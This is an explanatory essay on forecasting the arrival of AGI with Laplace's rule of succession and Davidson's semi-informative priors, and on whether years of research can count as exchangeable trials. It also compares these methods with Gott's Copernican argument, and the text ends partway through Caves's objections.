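# Can years of AI research be treated as repeated trials? Critiques of rule-of-succession forecasts of AGI

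## The rule of succession and how it was applied to AGI

The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century, is a formula for estimating how likely an event is to happen on the next occasion, using only the record of past occasions. It gives a usable answer even when the event has never happened, which makes it attractive to forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI research dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and AGI has been one of its central aims from the start. Forecasters who use the rule count each year without AGI as a failed attempt. They then use the rule to calculate the probability that AGI arrives next year, or by any later date.

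Tom Davidson made the fullest attempt of this kind in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. He started from Laplace's rule, found severe problems with it, and replaced it with a more general rule. Both rules treat years of research as repeated trials.

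### Laplace's rule

Laplace's example was the sunrise. Suppose someone knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last N days, and wants to estimate the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Using the fraction of past days with a sunrise, N/N, would make tomorrow's sunrise certain, whether N is three or a million. For an event that has not occurred in any of N trials, the same method gives 0/N, which would mean that it will never happen.

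Laplace supposed instead that each day is a trial with a constant chance p of success, that nobody knows p, and that before the first day every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This starting distribution is the prior, here a uniform one. The rule follows in a few lines, which are easiest to write for failures, since that is the AGI case. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all the values p might have gives

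P(n failures in a row) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same integral, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1), the chance of n failures in a row, gives the chance that the next trial fails after n failures, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore 1/(n + 2).

Sunrises count as successes rather than failures, so three in a row justify a confidence of 4/5 in a fourth. One can remember the rule by imagining that one success and one failure came before the real observations. After n real failures, 1/(n + 2) is then the share of successes among all the observations. Davidson traces these "virtual observations" to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and Davidson's own rule uses them heavily.

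In this model, p is constant, but the estimate of p falls with each failure, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, because each failure makes high values of p less credible.

### Exchangeable trials

A constant, unknown p makes sense for a bent coin, but it is harder to say what p would be for AGI, and nobody can inspect it. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a way to state the same assumption without mentioning p, which is to assume that the trials are exchangeable. Trials are exchangeable when reordering them does not change their joint probability, so the probability of a sequence of a given length depends only on how many successes it contains.

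Take three trials under Laplace's rule, write S for success and F for failure, and look at the sequences with exactly one success:

- SFF: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12
- FSF: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12
- FFS: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

The orders are equally probable, so the trials are exchangeable. They are not independent, since a failure on the first trial lowers the chance of success on the second from 1/2 to 1/3. Now suppose the chance of success is known to rise from 10% to 20% to 30% over the three trials. SFF then has a probability of 5.6%, FSF 12.6% and FFS 21.6%. The trials are no longer exchangeable, so Laplace's rule would be inappropriate.

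De Finetti's theorem applies to sequences of successes and failures that could continue without limit. If every finite stretch of such a sequence is exchangeable, then there is some distribution over p for which the probability of any particular run with s successes and f failures equals the average of pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. So a person who would regard the trials as exchangeable however many there were has to reason as if they were independent trials with an unknown p. The theorem does not specify the distribution over p, so Laplace's uniform prior is a further choice.

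The condition that the trials could go on without limit matters. If a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, opening them one at a time also gives exchangeable trials, but the trials end at the third door. Each empty door raises the chance that the prize is behind the next one, from 1/3 to 1/2 to certainty. In trials with a constant unknown p, a failure can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. A forecaster who is confident that AGI will arrive by some date is in the same position as the person opening doors, and Davidson lists the inability to express such a belief among the weaknesses of his framework.

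Exchangeability is therefore the assumption to test. It requires that someone in 1956 would have given the research effort of 1957, taken by itself, the same chance of producing AGI as the effort of 2019, and that every other reshuffling of the years would also leave the probabilities unchanged. If this holds, the theorem supplies the unknown p and only the prior remains to argue about. Otherwise, a better prior over p will not fix the calculation. AGI need only arrive once, so sequences that continue after a success are hypothetical. They concern whether a later year's work would have produced AGI if the earlier work had not. Davidson himself calls a constant chance per trial unrealistic, but defends the model by arguing that his results depend far more on the numbers he feeds into it than on its form.

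### Sixty-four failures

Counting from 1956 to the end of 2020 gives 64 failed years, and so a chance of 1/66, or about 1.5%, that AGI would arrive in 2021. For a more distant date one multiplies the chances of continued failure. Davidson worked with the end of 2036, because Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, had in 2016 put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%. That leaves sixteen more trials:

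65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81.

Each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 1 − 65/81, or 16/81, which is about 20%. (Davidson's printed product runs one factor further, to 81/82, but at the precision he reports the answer is the same.)

After n failures, the rule gives a chance of m/(n + 1 + m) of at least one success in the next m trials. Applied at the end of 2020, it gives even odds of AGI within another 65 years, by the end of 2085. Counting 2021 to 2026 as six more failures lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 16/81, or about 20%, to 10/81, or about 12%. Most of that drop comes from the shorter window, since the extra failures only lower the chance for a single year from 1/66 to 1/72.

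Davidson thinks 20% is too high, mainly because the same formula gives implausibly high probabilities at the start of the record. Before any failures, it puts the chance of AGI within m years at m/(m + 1), which is 50% for the first year of effort and 91% for the first ten. Switching to the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, only lowers the ten-year figure to 82%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a forecaster in 1956 could have known that. Even the optimistic organisers of the Dartmouth workshop hoped for a significant advance on one of their problems from a summer's work, which is much less than AGI. The high early probabilities carry over to later dates because, under Laplace's rule, past failures are the only reason to doubt that next year will bring success. Anyone who had other reasons for doubt at the outset should end up below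 20%.

He also objects that the early figures depend on the length of a trial. The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whether it lasts a month or a decade. The chance of AGI within the first decade is therefore 91% with ten one-year trials, 83% with five two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials, although nothing about AI research differs between these cases.

The choice of trial length barely changes the 20% forecast, because it matters little after a long run of failures. With monthly trials there are 768 failures on record and 192 trials to come, which gives 192/961, or 20.0%. Two-year trials give 8/41, or 19.5%. The objection is better read as a sign of a problem with the prior. The probability it gives to AGI in the first decade depends on whether a trial is a month or a year, so it can't be anybody's considered opinion about AI research.

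As trials get shorter, Laplace's formula approaches m/(t + m), where t is the time already spent and m the time still to come. This is a case of the Pareto distribution, which has a long tail. Before Davidson, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen used Laplace's rule as one argument for a Pareto distribution, in a working paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, announced in *New Paper* (2013). Unlike Davidson, they forecast when people will have a clear idea of how much progress still separates them from AGI, and compared this to predicting when a plane starts taxiing to the runway instead of when it takes off. They concluded that planners should put much more weight on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median would suggest.

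### Davidson's general rule

Davidson kept the constant unknown p and replaced the uniform prior with the wider family of beta distributions. In terms of virtual observations, the prior need no longer contain exactly one success and one failure. Let it contain v virtual successes, and let the first-trial probability, the chance that the very first trial succeeds, be 1/N. The prior then holds vN virtual observations in all. After n real failures the share of successes is v/(vN + n), so

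conditional chance = 1/(N + n/v),

where the conditional chance is the chance that the next trial succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. In the denominator, N stands for how hard the task looked beforehand and n/v for what the failures have added.

The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimated probability of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a plain-language guide to the framework, gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1/100. A hundred failures lower the estimate to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of having succeeded reaches 50% after N − 1 trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300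 therefore amounts to thinking, in 1956, that AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years.

With one virtual success and 64 failed years, the rule gives:

| First-trial probability | Chance in 2021 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

Sixty-four failures cut Laplace's estimate for a single year by a factor of 33, but they cut an initial estimate of 1/300 by less than a fifth. A forecaster who started at 1/300 and ignored the failures would put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 5.2%, while one who applied the rule would put it at 4.2%. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it by 2036, and that a figure below about 5% mainly reflects an expectation, held before the research began, that it would take hundreds or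 thousands of years. This is a problem for the method, because the record of failures was supposed to inform the forecast, yet with a low first-trial probability nearly all of the forecast comes from the prior.

The general rule solves the problem of trial length if the forecaster adjusts the first-trial probability to match the length chosen. Suppose the chance of AGI in the first 20 years of effort should be 10%. With one virtual success, this requires a first-trial probability of 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2161 for monthly trials. Both give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

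To get a forecast from the framework one has to supply four inputs: the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes, the start date from which failures count (Davidson's "regime start-time"), and the definition of a trial, which can be a calendar year or a percentage rise in research effort or computing power. His central first-trial probability for a calendar year is 1/300, which he chose by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies. With a 1956 start and one virtual success it yields the 4.2% in the table. (Epoch AI's guide gives 4% as the first-trial probability itself, apparently a mix-up with this result.)

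His headline figure is higher because it combines several versions of the rule. He gave 30% of the initial weight to calendar years, 30% to researcher-years, 30% to computing power and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He says he chose these weights by intuition. He then shifted weight away from the versions under which AGI was most likely to have arrived before 2021. He also expected research inputs to grow quickly, which means more trials before 2036. His central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with 1% from the low-end inputs and 18% from the high-end inputs. For 2100, the corresponding figures are 20%, 5% and 35%.

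Davidson meant these numbers as a prior, to be revised using other evidence. They might be reasonable for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much time, labour and computing had gone into AI research, and that AGI had not arrived. The calculation uses no information about what AI systems can do.

Open Philanthropy published the report with three outside reviews, one by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, one by Robin Hanson, and one by Joseph Halpern. Davidson added a reply to each.

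## Whether years or research efforts are exchangeable when inputs grow

AI research began with a handful of people in 1956. By 2019, according to a count that Davidson cites, 22,400 researchers were publishing in the field. If the years are exchangeable, a year's work by either group had the same chance, in advance, of producing AGI. Davidson does not fully accept this, writing that AGI seems to have had a larger chance of arriving in 1970 than in 1957. No prior over p can represent that view.

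### Why the chance of success can never rise

Let S(n) be the chance of n failures in a row. If every trial has the same unknown chance p of success, S(n) is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over whatever prior the forecaster holds. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the averages of the squares, then gives

S(n + 1)² ≤ S(n) × S(n + 2).

Dividing both sides by S(n) × S(n + 1) turns this into

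S(n + 1)/S(n) ≤ S(n + 2)/S(n + 1).

The left side is the chance that the next trial fails after n failures, and the right side is that chance after n + 1 failures. Since the chance of failure never falls, each additional failure either lowers the chance of success or leaves it unchanged, as it does when the forecaster already knows p.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the prior, so replacing Laplace's uniform distribution with one of Davidson's makes no difference. De Finetti's theorem extends the result to all exchangeable trials that could continue without limit. Anyone who thinks AGI is more likely this year than it was in 1957, given failure in every year before each date, must deny either that calendar years are exchangeable or that they could continue without limit as trials.

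When the trials can run out, the chance of success can rise after failures, as it did with the prize behind one of three doors. If an urn holds 100 tickets and exactly one is a winner, the first ticket drawn has a 1/100 chance of winning. After 64 losing tickets have been drawn and set aside, the next has a 1/36 chance.

If the urn is equally likely to hold 100 tickets or 10,000, the chance of winning still climbs at first, from about 0.5% on the first draw to about 1% on the hundredth. If the hundredth ticket also loses, the urn must hold 10,000, and the chance drops to 1 in 9,900. Failures raise the estimate by ruling out places where success could be, and lower it by showing that the task is bigger than hoped. A model with a constant unknown p can capture only the second effect.

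This matters to a forecaster who has some idea of an upper limit. Davidson gives the example of someone who is sure that AGI needs a training run of at least 10²⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and 90% confident that 10⁴⁰ will be enough. If each factor of ten counts as a trial, with one virtual success, the chance of AGI passes 50% by 10²³ and 75% by 10²⁹. The forecaster had no such optimism about the early part of the range, but the chance of success per trial can only fall as failures accumulate, so it has to start high for the total to reach 90% by 10⁴⁰.

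### Counting research effort instead of years

If the field does more work each year, an obvious fix is to count work instead of years. The simplest unit is a researcher-year, one person's research for one year. When Davidson tested how much each input affected the result, he found that Laplace's rule with this unit gives a 71% chance of AGI by 2036. With so many trials, this probability is nearly equal to the share of all research up to 2036 that was still to be done at the end of 2020. A 71% share corresponds to research growth of about 8% a year. Growth of 11% a year would raise the probability to 81%.

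A lower first-trial probability reduces these figures but does not change the long-run forecast. When a field grows at 11% a year, the latest year's work always makes up about a tenth of everything done so far. In the long run, the forecaster therefore gives AGI about a 10% chance of arriving next year, even after a thousand years of failure. Davidson rejects this definition of a trial as unreasonable.

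He prefers to count each 1% rise in total researcher-years as a trial. The justification comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ.

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. Above zero, earlier results make researchers more productive; below zero, good ideas are getting harder to find. Dividing by A^φ and adding up over time gives

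A = k R^(1/(1 − φ)),

where R is the total of researcher-years so far and k is another constant. Each 1% rise in R therefore produces the same percentage rise in A. If φ is 0.5, for example, A grows with the square of R, and 1% more research means 2.01% better technology.

The derivation requires φ to be less than 1, and there is decent evidence for that. Through the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate, whereas a φ of 1 or more would have made progress accelerate. Davidson also assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He calls this "not a trivial claim" and bases it on an impression that impressive breakthroughs do not become more frequent with each successive 1%. The derivation therefore assumes that percentage increases in A are exchangeable, which is more plausible than assuming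 that years are.

If a trial is defined as a 1% increase in total researcher-years, years become exchangeable again once the field has grown at a steady exponential rate for a while, because the total then grows at that rate too. Growth of 4.3% a year produces about 4.2 trials every year, and growth of 11% produces about 10.5, whether in the 1960s or the 2020s. The chance of AGI per year therefore still cannot rise. This definition doesn't support the view that AGI is likelier now than in 1957 because the field is larger, unless growth itself has sped up. If the number of researchers levels off, as it eventually must because the number of people is limited, each further year will bring fewer trials than the last.

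What the definition does change is the size of the forecast. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials, after n failures, is m/(N − 1 + n + m). For calendar years and N = 300 this is 16/379, the 4.2% from before. Davidson assumes that this figure would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research effort between 1930 and 2014. He puts the growth of AI research at 11%, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers. That is about 2.5 times as many trials a year, so 64 failures become 159 and the 16 years ahead become 40:

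40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%.

Both growth rates are open to dispute. The measures he found for AI range from 3% to 21% a year, which give results from 3.2% to 11%. Comparing AI with the fastest-growing fields, at 8.6%, cuts the result to 5.1%. However fast the field grows, the result cannot exceed 16/(64 + 16), or 20%, if its growth rate has been constant, because faster growth increases the number of past failures as well as future trials.

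### Counting computing power

Davidson also tries a third definition, in which a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computing power used to train a single AI system. The sums are easier in factors of ten, and the answers come out the same. He assumes that the price of computation fell by eleven factors of ten between 1956 and 2020. Spending on the largest training run went from a notional $1 to about $4.6 million, the estimated cost of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which adds 6.7 more. That makes 17.7 factors of ten without AGI. By 2036 he expects computation to become another hundred times cheaper. If spending reaches $100 million, 3.3 factors of ten lie ahead in all, and if it reaches $100 billion, 6.3. (A heading in his report misprints the larger sum as $100 million.)

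Even a forecaster with no initial doubts about AGI, for whom the N − 1 in the formula is negligible, is then stuck below

3.3/(17.7 + 3.3) = 16% or 6.3/(17.7 + 6.3) = 26%.

These ceilings are close to the 20% for steady growth, and the lower one is below it, since 3.3 factors of ten in 16 years would be slower than the average pace since 1956. In this framework, rapid growth in computing power, which is often offered as the reason to expect AGI soon, raises the probability only to the extent that it is faster than past growth, which has not produced AGI.

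The gap between the forecast and the ceiling depends on how hard AGI looked at the start. Nobody has a direct way to judge that for computing power, so Davidson converts his figure for calendar years. At 4.3% growth, the 299 years needed for even odds of AGI would multiply total researcher-years by about 10^5.5. He then needs an exchange rate between research and computing power. If one doubling of research is worth one doubling of computing power, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 13% on the lower spending forecast and 22% on the higher. If it is worth five doublings, the figures are about 7% and 12%.

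He favours five because OpenAI found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. Efficiency therefore doubled about 5.5 times while total research roughly doubled once. This evidence comes from one benchmark in one branch of AI, but relying on it nearly halves the forecast.

His central estimate for computing power, 15%, is an average over four models and both spending forecasts. Two of the models begin counting failures much later than 1956. One of these does not use a constant unknown p. It starts at 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the computation needed to run a human brain for two weeks, and ends at 10⁴¹, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolution. It gives each of the twenty factors of ten in between a 4% chance of being the one that yields AGI, and leaves a 20% chance that AGI requires more than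 evolution's total.

As in the urn example, the chance of success during the next tenfold increase rises with each failure, from 4% at the start to 17% at the end. The model gives 15% by 2036 on the lower spending forecast and 29% on the higher, more than any of the other three models. Leaving it out would lower the combined estimate only to about 14%, but including it is odd, since failure should not make later success more likely.

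These spending forecasts date from 2021, and the calculation needs to be redone as training runs grow. The lower path ends with a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times GPT-3's. Once a run of that size has failed to produce AGI, the 3.3 factors of ten separating it from GPT-3 count as further failures. If computing power then grew to the end of the $100 billion path, the ceiling on the probability of AGI during the remaining three factors of ten would be 3/24, or 12.5%.

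### Research that builds on itself

Defining trials as percentage increases in inputs accounts for growth, but it treats the first 1% increase after 1956 as no less likely to produce AGI than a 1% increase today. In the growth model, earlier results can speed up later research, through φ, but they cannot be prerequisites for it. If AGI needs a method that depends on an earlier one, the order of the work matters, and the early trials had no chance of producing AGI. A reader of Epoch AI's guide similarly objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success could be used to estimate that of later trials, and called the framework useless.

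Joseph Halpern, one of the outside reviewers, observed that if AGI takes three breakthroughs in sequence, a forecaster would have to recalculate the parameters after each. He also raised political shocks, such as a government hostile to AI research or an attack on a country that seems about to get AGI first. Exchangeability requires that reordering the years leave the probabilities unchanged, which is a stronger condition than giving each year the same chance. A ban on research would probably last, so neighbouring years would tend to share the same outcome more than distant ones, and reordering the years would change the probabilities. This is true even if nobody in 1956 could have said when such shocks would come, and so had no reason to rate one year above another.

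Davidson discusses the objection to repeated trials at length in his reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser's review, and his report offers three defences.

One fix is to start the count later, in 1966 if AGI was out of reach for the first ten years. He concedes that this is rough, because the real chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero.

He also argues that the forecast doesn't need trials. Any choice of inputs implies a curve showing how likely AGI is to arrive at each point, and one can judge that curve directly. He expects any other reasonable curve to give a chance by 2036 within a factor of two of his own, provided it reflects the same views about how hard AGI looked, how much to learn from failure and how fast inputs will grow. His checks mostly support this. Ignoring the failures makes little difference when the first-trial probability is 1/300. At 1/100,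 it raises the estimate from 8.9% to 15%, which is still within a factor of two.

He admits that the argument is not conclusive. Making it also means giving up the assumption that trials are exchangeable, which was the reason for using this family of curves. Without that assumption, he calls the choice "unmotivated". The curve then represents only a judgment about how difficult AGI is.

The remaining defence is to model the steps, and it comes closest to meeting the objection.

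### How many steps remain

Suppose AGI requires two independent tasks, each of which follows Davidson's general rule with a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of finishing both within 100 years is 25%, the same as for a single task with a first-trial probability of 1/300. But the chance of finishing both in the first year is only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 300 for the single task, and the chance per year then rises for decades before falling. Years are therefore not exchangeable for AGI, even though they are for each task.

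By the end of 2020 each task has a 64/163 chance of being complete, so the chance that both are is 15.4%. By the end of 2036 it is 20.0%. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance that it arrives by 2036 is

(20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4) = 5.4%.

With the chance over the first century held at about 25%, Davidson's forecast is 4.2% for a single task and 6.9% for a hundred tasks. He also simulated steps that researchers must complete in order. With ten steps, the chance per year stays low for longer, then overtakes that of the single-task model after about 50 years. From then on the two agree to within a factor of about two. Including the steps raises his forecast slightly because it shifts probability from the early decades, which have passed, to later ones.

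The result depends on holding the chance for the first century fixed. If a forecaster instead fixes the chance over 500 years, starts from 1/1000 and assumes a hundred independent tasks, the chance of AGI in the first century can be negligible. Davidson gives this some weight but thinks it unreasonable to be confident of it.

The forecast depends even more on not knowing how far the research has progressed. In the two-task model, a forecaster who knows only that AGI had not arrived by 2020 should think it 56% likely that one task was already finished. If it was, the other has an 8.9% chance of being finished by 2036, but if neither was, the chance of finishing both by then is 0.8%. Nearly all of the 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036 therefore comes from the possibility that one task was already finished, and anyone who could look inside the laboratories would have a good idea whether it was.

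Davidson calculates how such knowledge could change the forecast, using Laplace's prior, which gives a 20% chance of completing a single step by 2036. If two independent steps are known to remain after 64 years of attempts at each, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. For three steps it is (16/81)³, or 0.8%, and for five it is 0.03%. The result for three remaining steps is the same whether there were originally three or a thousand, because if the steps are independent, completing 997 of them provides no evidence about the rest. That is hard to believe of real research, and Davidson calls the independence assumption aggressive. If the three steps were so closely related that solving one meant solving all of them, the chance would again be 20%.

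The forecast also depends on when work on the remaining steps began. Suppose researchers have been working on the three remaining steps for only five years. Laplace's rule then gives each step a 16/22 chance of being completed by 2036, and all three together a 38% chance. Laplace's prior is too generous for that number to be taken seriously. But the same 64 years without AGI are compatible with both 0.8% and 38%, depending on what people know about the work still to be done.

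Davidson deliberately leaves such knowledge out, but he suggests extrapolating from progress toward the goal instead when people can measure what fraction they have completed, as with the number of transistors on a chip. Including such knowledge can change the forecast substantially. Ruling out AGI before 2025, which he thought the state of the art in 2021 might justify, cuts his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. He also notes that rapid growth in the number of AI researchers is a sign of impressive progress, and that his definitions of a trial account for the extra research but not for this evidence.

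He listed running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research among the tasks that AI systems in 2021 were not close to doing as well as people. Suppose that in one year AI systems learn to do the science and write the novels, but still cannot run the company. AGI as he defines it has not arrived, so the rule counts the year as another failure and lowers the estimate of p by exactly as much as if there had been no progress.

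## When to start counting, and the comparison with Gott's Copernican argument

Nearly every calculation so far has taken 1956 as the first year of trying, and forecasts under Laplace's rule depend heavily on that choice. Davidson found that, as of the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 7% if the count begins in 1800, 20% if it begins in 1956 and 43% if it begins in 2000. Under the rule, the chance of success within the next 16 years after n failed years is 16/(n + 17), where n is 220 for the 1800 start, 64 for 1956 and 20 for 2000.

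### Candidate dates

Davidson wants to start counting from a date before which the failure to build AGI is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. The natural choice is 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Other candidates are 1945, which he gives as the date of the first digital computer, and 1800, for the industrial revolution. Another is about 1650, when philosophers started trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, which one could see as the same project without the machines. One can even argue for 5000 BC, because people have tried to automate parts of their work since society began, and AGI would automate all of it.

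One reason to start counting in 2000 is that earlier researchers lacked the hardware. Davidson's colleague Joseph Carlsmith estimated that matching the human brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a machine that fast first became available for $1 billion around 2000. This start date fits awkwardly with the rest of the framework, which leaves out estimates of how much computation AGI needs. The same reasoning also makes later start dates hard to rule out. If the failures of the 1970s don't count because computers were too slow, someone can argue that the failures of 2005 don't count because the right methods were missing. Restarting the count at the end of 2026 would give a 10/11 chance of AGI by the end of 2036 under Laplace's rule.

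A lower first-trial probability makes the choice much less important, at least among the modern dates. With one virtual success, the chances of AGI by the end of 2036, again as seen from the end of 2020, are:

| Start date | First-trial probability 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/100 | 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43% | 12% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 1945 | 17% | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| 1650 | 4.1% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
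| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% |

With an initial estimate of 1/100, moving the start from 1945 to 2000 raises the forecast only from 8.4% to 12%, because failures barely reduce an estimate that is already low. Davidson's central estimate puts 85% of the weight on a 1956 start and 15% on 2000, while his high-end estimate puts 80% on 2000. The later start matters more when trials are increases in research effort, because it discards more failures in a fast-growing field. In that case, it raises his high-end figure from 15% to 25%.

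### Discounting the distant past

The bottom row of the table is about 0.2% whatever the prior, because the prior has little effect after seven thousand failures. Davidson calls this estimate misleading because it gives a year in the Bronze Age the same chance of producing AGI as a year in the 1990s, although technology now advances far faster.

He therefore gives ancient years less weight, in three ways, each scaled so that a year since 1956 counts as one trial on average. Weighting years by world population gives 168 trials between 5000 BC and 1956. Weighting them by economic growth gives 220, and weighting them by technological progress gives 139. He measures technological progress by growth in French GDP per person, since France has usable data and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. He expects this to understate ancient progress, which often increased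 population instead of income per person, so 139 is probably too low.

With a first-trial probability of 1/100, a start in 5000 BC now gives between 4.0% and 5.0%, about half the figure for a 1956 start. Even Laplace's prior gives only 5.3% to 7.3%. But getting these figures requires accepting that calendar years are not exchangeable over long stretches of history.

The discounting also shows that starting the count earlier has the same effect as starting in 1956 with a lower first-trial probability, which amounts to judging that AGI looked harder then. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures, so only the sum of N and n matters. Someone who starts in 5000 BC at 1/100 and counts 139 failures has a probability of 1/239 by 1956. Someone who starts in 1956 at 1/239 has the same distribution over p, so both will respond in the same way to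 every later failure.

A prior can also be converted into a start date. Davidson's central figure for 1956, 1/300, is what Laplace's rule gives after 298 failures. Without any discounting, that means counting from 1658, within a decade of his date for the philosophers. His objection to Laplace's prior could therefore be restated as an objection to the start date. Anyone who finds 1/300 arbitrary can ask whether 1658 is any better, and the failures since 1956 don't help decide, because both descriptions give them the same probability.

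### Gott's random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast how long something will last from its age alone, without trials or a first-trial probability. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he gave even odds that it came during the middle half of the Wall's existence. In that case, the Wall would last for another one-third to three times its current age, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down twenty years after his visit. Gott published the general argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The principle is named after Copernicus, who denied that the Earth has a special place.

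Suppose something has lasted for a time t and will last for T in all. If the moment of observation is random, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing ends within a further time m if T is less than t + m, which is to say if t/T is greater than t/(t + m). So

P(end within m) = 1 − t/(t + m) = m/(t + m).

A 95% interval excludes the first and last fortieth of the lifetime. If 1/40 of the lifetime has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and if 39/40 has passed, it is 1/39 as long. The blog post *Against the Copernicans* (Crooked Timber, 2007) reproduces Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland's general formula, in which the chance that the future lasts between a and b times as long as the past is 1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1). Setting a = 1/39 and b = 39 gives 39/40 − 1/40, or 95%.

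At the end of 2026, AI research without AGI will have lasted 70 years. Gott's formula puts the chance that this period ends by the end of 2036 at 10/80, or 12.5%. Laplace's rule gives 10/81, or 12.3%. Gott's 95% interval for the end of the period runs from the autumn of 2028 to about the year 4756.

The two figures are probabilities of slightly different events. In Gott's argument, the period ends when the thing ceases to exist or when nobody is left to observe it. A period of AI research without AGI could end because people give up, so 12.5% is strictly an upper bound on the chance of AGI. In Davidson's framework, a year without research does not count as a trial.

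Gott's argument doesn't help with the start date either. Counting from 2000 gives 10/36, or 28%, and counting from 1650 gives 2.6%.

### Why the two formulas agree

Divide each year into k equal trials. Laplace's rule then gives

km/(kt + 1 + km) = m/(t + m + 1/k),

and the 1/k disappears as the trials shrink. It came from Laplace's virtual failure, which lasts one trial and so takes up less and less time. The virtual success remains.

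In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI recommended replacing Laplace's rule with this limit. For a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake, the limit gives a 1/2 chance of an earthquake in the next ten. Laplace's rule gives 1/3 if each trial is ten years long and 10/21 if each trial is one year long.

Their derivation shows how much depends on the virtual success. They assume that events arrive at a constant unknown rate λ and look for a prior that stays the same whether time is measured in days or years. Only a prior proportional to 1/λ does. It works if the record contains at least one event. If there are none, the prior puts so much weight on rates near zero that the total stays infinite however long the failures continue, and their formula gives the absurd answer that the event will never happen.

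Sevilla and Erdil repair this by adding one virtual success. They defend the repair by taking the limit of Laplace's rule and by using a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a method that favours hypotheses with short computer programs. Both arguments assume that success will come eventually. For AI research, the whole 12.5% comes from that one virtual success. Half a virtual success would give 6.5%, and none would give zero.

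An argument about units leads to the same place. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, used dimensional analysis as one justification for their Pareto distribution. If the time already spent is the only length of time a forecaster knows, the chance of lasting from t to t + m can depend only on the ratio (t + m)/t. The chances also have to multiply: lasting from year 70 to year 100 means lasting from 70 to 80 and then from 80 to 100. The only decreasing functions that satisfy this are powers of the ratio, so the chance of lasting that long is

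(t/(t + m))ᵛ

for some positive v. This v is the number of virtual successes. Ignorance about time scales therefore fixes the shape of the forecast but leaves v open, and both Laplace's rule and Gott's argument set it to 1.

Laplace assumed a constant chance per trial and a uniform prior over that chance. Gott assumed only that the observer arrives at a random moment, and nothing about how the process ends. The objection that research years are not exchangeable therefore does not apply to Gott's argument, but anyone using it must justify the assumption of a random moment. The close match between 12.5% and 12.3% is no reason for extra confidence, since neither calculation uses any fact about AI except its age.

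### Caves's objections and Gott's replies

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves first objects that Gott's argument lacks a prior, a point Buch had already made in a letter to *Nature*. Before Gott knew the Wall's age, he could fairly say that his visit had an even chance of falling in the middle half of its existence. Once he knew that the Wall was eight years old, he needed a view about how long such walls last before he could say anything about its future.

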